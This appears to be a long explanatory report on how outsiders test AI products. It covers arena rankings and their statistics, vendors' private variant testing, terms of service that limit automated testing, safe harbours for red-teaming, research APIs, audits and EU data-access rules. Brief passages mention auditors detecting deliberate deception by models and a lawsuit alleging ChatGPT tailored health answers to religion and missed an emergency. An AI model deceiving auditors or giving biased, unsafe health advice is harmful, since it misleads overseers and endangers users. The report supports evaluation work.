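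Human help is the item testers are most likely to overlook. If an agent asks which market a report should cover and the tester replies "Germany", the agent has information that a competitor may have had to guess. Writing the replies in advance, as proposed for the triage tests, would solve this, and the tester should also count how often each agent asks. Approvals matter too, because an agent that needs permission for every command takes more of the customer's time than one that works alone, even if both finish the task.

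## Arena rankings and the limits of comparing products across them

Researchers who test packaged agents usually choose the tasks themselves, but on an arena, members of the public ask the questions and judge the answers. A visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed systems side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It has separate rankings for text, code, search, images and other uses.

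### How votes become a score

A plain win rate would flatter a system that happened to meet weak opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system one score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one system beats the other. If A's score is *d* points above B's, then on the usual scale:

*odds that A wins* = 10^(*d*/400)

*chance that A wins* = *odds* / (1 + *odds*)

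A 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to 1, so A has a 64% chance of winning (1.78/2.78). A 10-point lead gives 51%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose X beats Y in 64 of 100 votes, and Y beats Z in 64 of 100. X's score will be 100 points above Y's and 200 above Z's, so the formula predicts that X would beat Z 76% of the time, even if voters never compared the two. The prediction fails if Z is good at exactly the things X does badly. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Arena by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), lists two further conditions: the votes must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of opponents must connect every system to every other.

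The scores are also uncertain. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model joins the ranking after at least 1,000 votes and usually more. With 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the 95% interval is about ±22 points. Many models can fall within that range. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Arena's top model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, equivalent to a lead of only 56 points.

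### What competes in each arena

Arena's policy admits models that the public can get as open weights, through an API, or in a service such as the Gemini app or ChatGPT. It also admits early releases that people can try on Arena itself. Being available in ChatGPT makes a model eligible, but it does not mean that Arena collects answers from the ChatGPT app. The policy requires vendors to keep a launched model's API available for 30 days. Visitors read the answers in Arena's own window, without ChatGPT's memory or layout. A text ranking is therefore evidence about a model as Arena runs it. The Stanford audit found that the order of close competitors can change between the API and the app.

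Arena's settings can also differ from a customer's. Many entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* have names such as gpt-6-astra-max, where "max" means the highest reasoning effort, while most customers probably keep the default. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let the vendor choose a system prompt for the test, but the current version no longer mentions this.

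Some entries come closer to a finished product. In July 2026 Arena added "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)" to its coding ranking, and three weeks later it added the same model without the "codex-harness" label. The label suggests that the first entry ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. That entry is more useful to readers interested in Codex, since a harness can change a model's results.

Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, ranks orchestrators, the models that decide which tools an agent uses. They all run in Arena's own harness, so the ranking does not cover Claude Code or Codex as sold. Users do not compare two answers. Arena assigns each session a model at random and measures what happens, including whether the user marks the task as a success, praises or complains about the work, and accepts corrections. It also counts failed commands and calls to tools that don't exist. The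 score is a difference between two averages:

*net improvement* = *average outcome with this model* − *average outcome across all models*

Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so the best model's net improvement over the average is 10 points. If a fourth model with an 80% success rate is added, the average rises to 65% and the 70% model's net improvement falls to 5 points, although its own success rate has not changed. Arena also rewrote its measures of steerability and command-line errors in autumn 2026, and many models' scores changed.

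*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for agents that operate a computer, which can be single models or systems of cooperating agents. Two entrants do the same task at the same time on identical virtual desktops, and a judge watches replays and chooses the better result. The arena can test a complete agent system only if that system accepts CoArena's tools in place of its own. The paper contains no measurements of real products, and its authors work for the company that makes the arena.

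*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models at data analysis, all run in one harness, LAMBDA. Its ranking is based on 2,038 votes from 779 users, who supplied their own data and questions. Claude Opus 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Sol second. The result applies to these models inside LAMBDA, not to the data analysis features of the Claude app or ChatGPT.

| Ranking | What competes | What surrounds it | What decides the score |
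|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | A model at a particular setting | Arena's chat window | Votes by the people who asked |
| Agent Arena | An orchestrator model | Arena's harness | Users' reactions and tool errors |
| CoArena | A model or a multi-agent system | Identical desktops and fixed tools | Votes by people who watch replays |
| DSArena | A model | The LAMBDA harness | Votes by the people who supplied the data |

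Arena names can mislead because unrelated arenas may share one. *Agent Arena* (2025), a page from Factory, which sells the coding agent Droid, gives ratings from an unrelated arena of the same name. That arena did rank packaged agents, with Droid first at 1330, Codex at 1301 and Claude Code at 1242.

### Why scores from two arenas don't match up

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so an arena could add 500 points to every score without changing any predictions. Each arena picks its own starting point, and some also pick their own spread. Sun and colleagues' formula has one setting for the centre of the scale and another for the number of points that correspond to odds of ten to one. If 400 points correspond to those odds, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning; if 200 points do, the same lead means a 76% chance. Claude Code's score of 1242 therefore can't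 be compared with a Claude model's score on Arena.

Even if both arenas used the same scale, their scores would not be directly comparable, because people bring different questions to each. Suppose X beats Y on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of search prompts. If 80% of an arena's prompts are about coding and the rest are searches, X wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%, of the votes. If only 20% are about coding, it wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%, or 46%. X would be 100 rating points ahead of Y on the first arena and 28 behind on the second. X leads wherever coding makes up more than a third of the prompts.

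Arenas differ in how much of their use is coding. Writing and debugging code made up 26% of tasks in one week of Agent Arena. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with models that AI agents had trained, found that coding made up 8% of the questions that could be sorted by subject. For a customer who mostly writes code, a coding ranking is more useful than an overall one.

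The mix of prompts can also change within one arena. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These chats tend to have longer, harder prompts and more coding, so a score could move without any change in the model.

The date of a score also matters because the product itself can change. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena's changelog entry has no explanation, but Anthropic had added a stricter safety classifier in June, so earlier voters may have judged a different system. Comparing a saved copy of the old score with a rival's new one would mix results from two periods.

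### Linking two arenas through a shared competitor

A system that competes in both arenas can serve as a common reference. Suppose A scores 1,250 in one arena, where the reference scores 1,200, and B scores 1,080 in another, where the reference scores 1,000. A is 50 points above the reference and B is 80 above it, so B is 30 points ahead of A despite its lower score. That lead corresponds to a 54% chance of B beating A.

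For this to work, the reference must be the same version with the same settings in both arenas, and a point must mean the same thing in both. A's lead over the reference must also hold for the other arena's questions and voters, which is the hardest condition to meet. In the example of X and Y, suppose Y is the reference and a third system, W, competes only in the search-heavy arena, where it scores 50 points above Y. X scores 100 points above Y in the coding-heavy arena, so linking the two arenas through Y puts X 50 points ahead of W. But X scores 28 points below Y in the search-heavy arena, so W would lead X by 78 points there. The linked estimate is off by 128 points and ranks X and W in the wrong order.

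Huang and colleagues linked two arenas in October 2026. They gave ten AI agents the same base model to train into an assistant, and visitors to the first arena compared the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The ten new models competed in a second arena, but visitors never compared them directly with the old ones. NVIDIA Instruct, the chip maker's own assistant version of the same base model, linked the two arenas by appearing in both.

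| Model | Score, first arena | Score, second arena | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct, first | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,094 | 1,054 | – | – |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 1,061 | +1 | +7 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 1,019 | −207 | −35 |

The reference model, NVIDIA Instruct, lost 40 points without changing. The researchers set the average score in each arena to 1,000, so an unchanged model's score drops when the other models improve. The Astra-trained model's score fell 34 points, but it gained six points relative to the reference. Eight of the ten models gained on the reference, and the median change was 28 points.

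That median is weak evidence of improvement. The ratings used 795 votes in the first arena and 1,096 in the second. If the votes were evenly spread across models, each model's score has a standard error of roughly 29 points in the first arena and 25 in the second. The change in a gap combines four scores, so its standard error is about 54 points. The DeepSeek-trained model's gain of 172 points is far too large to be chance, but most of the other changes could be. All ten changes also depend on the same two scores for NVIDIA Instruct. If chance lowered its score by 28 points in the second arena, all ten models would seem to have gained 28 points.

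Adjusting for style also changes the scores. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first arena, so Huang and colleagues added terms for length, lists, headers and bold text to the Bradley–Terry formula. The adjusted scores estimate who would win if both answers were alike in these respects. The Astra-trained model was 21 points behind NVIDIA Instruct with the adjustment and 93 behind without it. Its typical answer had shrunk from 519 tokens to 305, which lost it votes, and the adjustment corrected for this. Length also had more influence on votes in the second arena, with a coefficient of 0.39 compared with 0.17, though the two intervals overlap.

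A tester can make such a link more reliable by including several shared competitors. If one competitor's rating is 40 points lower on the second scale and another's is 120 points lower, a single correction will not work. Putting the old and new models in the same arena would be better still.

### Voters who become harder to please

Even a perfect link works only if the voters judge the reference by the same standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared votes on the same pair of models over time, using only dated vendor versions and open models with fixed weights so that the models themselves stayed the same.

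The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Voters seem to have judged each answer against the best AI they knew, and AI was improving quickly. An average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same in both months.

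Harder questions could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty, but the data lacked the prompts themselves, so they can't rule out every change in what people asked. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share, but the finding that newcomers were harsher from the start does not depend on following the same person over time.

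Comparisons between models were much more stable, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Rising standards can still affect a Bradley–Terry score if the arena counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as Huang and colleagues do. For example, if a model wins 64% of decisive votes and there are no ordinary ties, its lead shrinks from 84 points to 76 when "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes.

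The bigger problem is with absolute ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a mark for success. If a product receives fewer of these each month, it may have become worse or its users may expect more. Testers can use ratings of unchanged models to distinguish the two. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for each model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A tester could do the same by having people rate a fixed open model alongside the product. Agent Arena's method also gives some protection, because it compares each model with the average of the others and gives recent sessions more weight.

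### Private tests and the Llama 4 dispute

Vendors can test unreleased models on Arena under invented names. Singh and colleagues examined this practice using data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main arena in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. A vendor could see the scores, publish the best variant and withdraw the rest. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena.

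Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner has probably been lucky. The paper's simulation puts the gain at about 100 points from testing ten variants, but about 50 points from testing 20. These estimates can't both describe the same situation. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. The first estimate implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27.

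LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. With 3,000 decisive votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

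The two sides disagree partly because variants can differ in quality as well as luck. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but not a real difference in quality, and LMArena considers it useful for vendors to find their best model. But the best model on the arena is the one its voters like most, possibly only because it writes longer answers. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix with 70% arena data, which raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

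Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. But a vendor that can discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

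The two sides' figures on access to data are closer than their argument suggests. LMArena wrote that open models had received 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top of the arena, but Meta released a different version to the public. Singh and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that a ranked model may differ from the one customers can use. This is a simpler problem than private testing, which inflates the score of the released model.

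Arena has since tightened its rules, but vendors can still test several variants and keep the results private. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) promised that if a vendor had tested more than ten variants, it would mark the score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. By April 2026 a vendor that wanted a score for an early release also had to confirm in writing that the public version would be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

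Arena also adopted Singh and colleagues' proposal to list the models it retires. It has not adopted their two main proposals, to publish every private score and to limit variants to, for example, three at a time. Outsiders may also find the rankings harder to check. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking, but it now describes its releases as a fraction of its data.

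### Near-duplicate entries

A vendor can also benefit from luck without private tests, by publicly entering several nearly identical models. Suppose two vendors each enter one equally good model, and no other model comes close. Each vendor has a 50% chance of coming first. If one of them enters a second copy of its model, it has two of the three equal entries, so its chance rises to about 67%.

Hays and colleagues proved that copies can help in this way even if every voter behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They call this the lottery ticket effect. A copy also takes votes from the vendor's other models and from competitors, which can help or hurt, but this effect becomes small as the number of votes grows. The benefit is greatest for a model with a real but uncertain chance of winning, while a weak model gains nothing from being copied.

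Their remedy is to have each vendor rank its own entries before the arena publishes the results. If the votes produce a different order, the entries that are out of order all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a vendor ranks model A above its copy. If A scores 1,215 and the copy 1,200, A keeps its 1,215. If A scores 1,200 and the copy 1,215, both get 1,200. The vendor's best score is A's score in either case, so the copy gives the vendor no extra chance at a high score. The method also corrects some errors between models that really differ, provided the vendor knows which is better.

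Hays and colleagues tested the method only in simulations based on Arena's data, and Arena's current policy has no such rule. Their result also matters for honest entries. In July 2026 Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text ranking at both high and maximum effort. Customers may want to compare the two settings, but if both perform about equally well, Anthropic also gets two chances at a good position. A reader comparing vendors should therefore check how many entries each has near the top.

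### Clues to a product's identity

Blind voting works only if voters can't tell which system wrote an answer. Some voters try to make a system reveal its name, so Arena uses a language model to find those conversations and discards the votes from them. In July 2025, the discarded votes were less than 4% of the total. The filter can't catch voters who recognise a system without asking.

Voters may recognise a product by its style. A regular ChatGPT user, for example, may know its emojis, its headings or the way it ends with an offer of more help. The classifiers in the study of API gateways nearly always recognised a model's answers from its official API. People are probably much worse at this, but even a small share of voters who can do it can affect the ranking. If two systems are equally good and 10% of voters recognise one of them and always choose it, that system wins 55% of the votes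 and leads by about 35 rating points.

Arena's own data contain a hint of such an effect. In the comparisons it inserted into ordinary chats, voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. They may have recognised the style, or the new answer may have fitted better with what came before. Arena added a term to its formula to remove the advantage. Its usual style adjustment covers length, lists, headers and bold text, but not tone, emojis or speed.

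DSArena users choose one of the two models themselves, which gives them another clue. The site hides which report that model wrote, but users may guess from the writing. They may also choose a model they already trust for the kind of analysis they need, so the pairings are not random. Agent Arena goes furthest in hiding names, because it does not tell users which orchestrator they had even after they give feedback.

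Speed is a clue to a system's identity whenever answers appear as they are written, since a reasoning model may pause for a minute while another starts at once. CoArena avoids this by showing replays only after both agents have finished, though an experienced judge may still recognise an agent by how it works through a task.

An arena for finished products would have to hide more than an arena for models, because citation buttons, a notice that the model has changed, or a reference to a saved memory could each reveal which product wrote an answer. The organiser could copy the text into a neutral page and show both answers at the same moment, but this would remove differences in speed and layout, which customers care about. One solution is to collect blind votes on the text, measure waiting times separately, and then ask a second group to rate the full products with their names visible.

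## What terms of service, laws and vendors allow outside testers to do

An arena for finished products would have to collect answers from the vendors' apps, and the terms of those apps often forbid using scripts to do this. Anthropic's consumer terms, as of July 2026, prohibit access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or the company's explicit permission. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 prohibit customers from "automatically or programmatically" extracting data. They also forbid getting around rate limits and using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.

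The exception for API keys gives researchers a reason to test the API instead of the product most people use. A researcher with 10,000 questions can send them to Claude's API by script, but needs permission to do the same in the Claude app.

Other clauses are harder to apply to research. Grading a chatbot's answers does not create a competing product, but training software on them might, depending on the software and the clause's wording. Anthropic also prohibits reverse engineering its services, but it is unclear whether that includes asking Claude to reveal its hidden instructions.

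### The effect on research

Lipphardt and colleagues first tried to enter their 100 sensitive statements with Selenium, a program that controls a web browser. Selenium could not submit them, reportedly because of protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with automated traffic. The team pasted all 200 app prompts by hand instead, once each. They also wanted to use Gemini as a third LLM judge, but its API blocked every attempt for stated safety reasons.

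Wang and colleagues automated the apps, using 11 accounts to collect about 51,000 answers. They sent at most 150 messages every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a vendor's rate limit, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. Automation was possible in spring 2026, but any of the vendors could have stopped the testing of its app by suspending a few accounts.

Safety researchers run a greater risk of suspension because their prompts look like misuse. An automated abuse detector receives the same requests for help with violence whether a researcher or an attacker sends them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers fear account suspension or legal action if they test a system or publish the results.

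### Vendors' reasons and the proposed remedies

Vendors have good reasons for some of these limits. Scripts use computing capacity, chat logs contain private information, and details of a safety filter can help people evade it. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls can restrict who sees certain information, and that an auditor who works for several rivals could pass one company's secrets to another.

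How strongly these reasons apply depends on the test. A researcher who asks 200 questions from a new account sees nobody else's data and uses no more capacity than a busy customer. Preventing abuse is a stronger reason to restrict such a test, because the vendor can't tell from the prompts alone whether the sender is a researcher.

| Remedy | What it would give testers | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
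| Legal safe harbour | Protection from lawsuits and, in some versions, suspension | Everything inside the product |
| Coordinated flaw reporting | A way to reach the vendor and get a response | The cause of the flaw, unless the vendor explains it |
| Published system prompts | The wording of the vendor's instructions | Filters, routing and any unpublished prompts |
| Version identifiers | The date of each change | What changed, unless the vendor describes it |
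| Research API | The consumer product's behaviour at scale | The reasons for that behaviour |
| Confidential audit | Internal components and records, for the auditors | Much of the evidence, for everyone else |

### Safe harbours and flaw reporting

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

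Brundage and colleagues support both kinds of protection for researchers who disclose their rules for testing, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. If a dispute arose, someone would decide afterwards whether the researcher had met these conditions. This answers the objection that attackers could claim to be researchers, but leaves honest researchers with some risk. Companies could offer much of this protection without a new law by publishing which tests they permit and promising not to retaliate.

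Coordinated flaw reporting comes from cybersecurity. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw after the vendor has had time to fix it. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have reporting channels for many kinds of harm.

Many chatbot flaws appear in only some answers, which makes them harder to report than ordinary software bugs. The vendor needs the prompts, account settings, dates and number of runs to tell whether a fix has made the flaw less common.

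### Published prompts, version identifiers and a research API

Testers can use published system prompts to check whether a change in an app's answers coincided with a change in its instructions, though the prompts alone don't reproduce the app. The objection that prompts are trade secrets is fairly weak, since copies of many already circulate and Anthropic publishes its core prompts. A vendor could withhold the lines that describe how it detects abuse, as long as it marked the omissions.

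A product could display a single version code that changes whenever the vendor replaces the model, prompt, filter or router. Testers would then know when to repeat an old test, even if the vendor's records omit the change. The code would reveal even less than those records do, since it wouldn't show how any component works.

Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies that sell health AI to consumers to provide a research API that reproduces the product customers use. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Outsiders can't recreate such a case through the ordinary API because it lacks ChatGPT's personalization.

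With a research API, a tester could invent two users whose histories differ only in religion, describe the same symptoms for both, and repeat the test 200 times. If the product recommended emergency care more often for one user than the other, the religious detail would be the likely cause. Because the users are invented, the test would not expose any real patient's records.

The vendor could limit access to the research API to approved researchers and forbid them to train models on its answers, which would address most concerns about abuse and copying. It would be harder to trust that the API matches the app, because the vendor would run it and could let the two differ by accident or give testers a better model than customers get. Someone would still have to compare the two using ordinary accounts, and would need a safe harbour to avoid suspension.

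### Confidential access for auditors

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. With a model's weights, they can attack it more effectively and study how it produces its answers. The developer's documents and internal test results can also help them choose better tests.

Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into four levels of audit. The first takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors can query several versions of a model and switch the safety classifiers on and off. The second takes months, costs $1 million or more, and includes samples of training logs, interviews with staff, and a check that the audited model is the one customers receive. The third and fourth would give auditors continuous access and could let them detect most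 or nearly all deliberate deception, but these levels are not yet feasible.

This kind of access would let auditors separate the effects of changes that a vendor made at the same time, which outsiders can't do. An auditor who can run the old and new models with the safety filter on and off can tell how much the model and the filter each contributed to a change in refusals.

Auditors can protect the company's secrets by working at its offices, using monitored computers, or running tests in a secure environment. This environment should also prevent the company from watching the tests and training its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides during evaluations, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

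Confidential audits address vendors' concerns about secrecy better than the other remedies, but they require the public to trust the auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may go easy on companies that choose and pay them, and that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Several people who worked on the paper are at organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from greater demand for audits.

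### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online services, makes some outside access compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", a label that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT, whose search function had about 159 million monthly EU users, as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. According to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026), it was the first AI chatbot on the list of designated services.

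From January 2027, EU rules will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, undergo an annual independent audit, and give researchers access to data. Companies choose their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in a voluntary audit (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Until the duties take effect, researchers cannot use them to get data from OpenAI.

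It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision does not appear to separate these functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They think ordinary chat may still qualify as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't qualify, researchers studying web citations would have a stronger claim to data than researchers studying long conversations about delusions.

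The Act can also cover AI search that is part of an already designated search engine. Google submitted a risk assessment for AI Overviews, its AI summaries above search results, before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe:

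| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible in the service's interface | Not public |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Where to apply | The company | A national regulator |
| Timing | Without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible | The regulator normally decides within 80 working days whether to request the data |

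Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to elections, public health or children. They must also disclose their funding and protect any personal data.

The public-data route was designed for services where many people can see the same post. Most ChatGPT answers go to a single user, so it is unclear how much of its output counts as publicly accessible. Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data, but that may not include the right to send the product thousands of new questions.

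Researchers could use the non-public route to learn things that no black-box test can show, such as how often ChatGPT's router moved distressed users to another model. But as *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes, they have to request specific data without knowing what the company holds. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, which should help, but the catalogues don't have to be complete.

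The process is also slow compared with product updates. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, so a researcher who applied in early January 2027 might wait until about the end of April for the regulator's decision. In spring 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 38 days after its last update to GPT-5.3 Instant. The process is therefore better suited to studying past records than to monitoring the current product.

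A company can't refuse a request simply because the data are commercially sensitive. It can ask for tighter security, such as having researchers analyse the data in a protected environment without taking a copy. In an early test of these rules, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read the AI Overview.

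### Whether supplied data match what users see

Social media companies have supplied data under Article 40 for longer than AI companies have. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested whether the data from TikTok and Instagram's owner, Meta, match what users see. They used two sock puppet accounts that followed political content, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts and looked for them through the companies' research APIs.

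| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts shown to the account that researchers could retrieve (%) | About 75 | About 50 |
| Data fields sent to the browser that researchers could also get (%) | 17 | 42 |

The 50% figure for Instagram is out of date because it reflects an old rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the cutoff to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The newest cutoff would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts.

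Many of the missing TikTok posts had probably disappeared from TikTok itself, since only 77% were still online in early March 2025. Just 54% of the political posts remained, compared with 79% of the others, so researchers who collected data later would miss much of the material most relevant to an election. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete posts that are no longer available. The rule protects people who remove their posts, but it prevents others from checking the original analysis.

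The percentages for data fields are less informative, because many fields may be of no use to researchers. The TikTok figure also comes from an earlier comparison, in July 2023, and the Instagram figure is based on one post. It matters more which fields are missing. They appear to include content warnings, fact-checking labels and signs that a platform had limited a post's reach, though Bekavac and Mayer inferred these meanings from the fields' names.

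A chatbot's research API could leave out equally important information, such as whether a filter had altered an answer or a router had changed the model. Testers could detect some differences by sending the same questions to the research API and the app. If exactly one of the two gave the right answer on 6% of questions, testers using 200 questions would detect a true five-point gap in accuracy about 80% of the time. Lipphardt's team pasted the same number of app prompts by hand.
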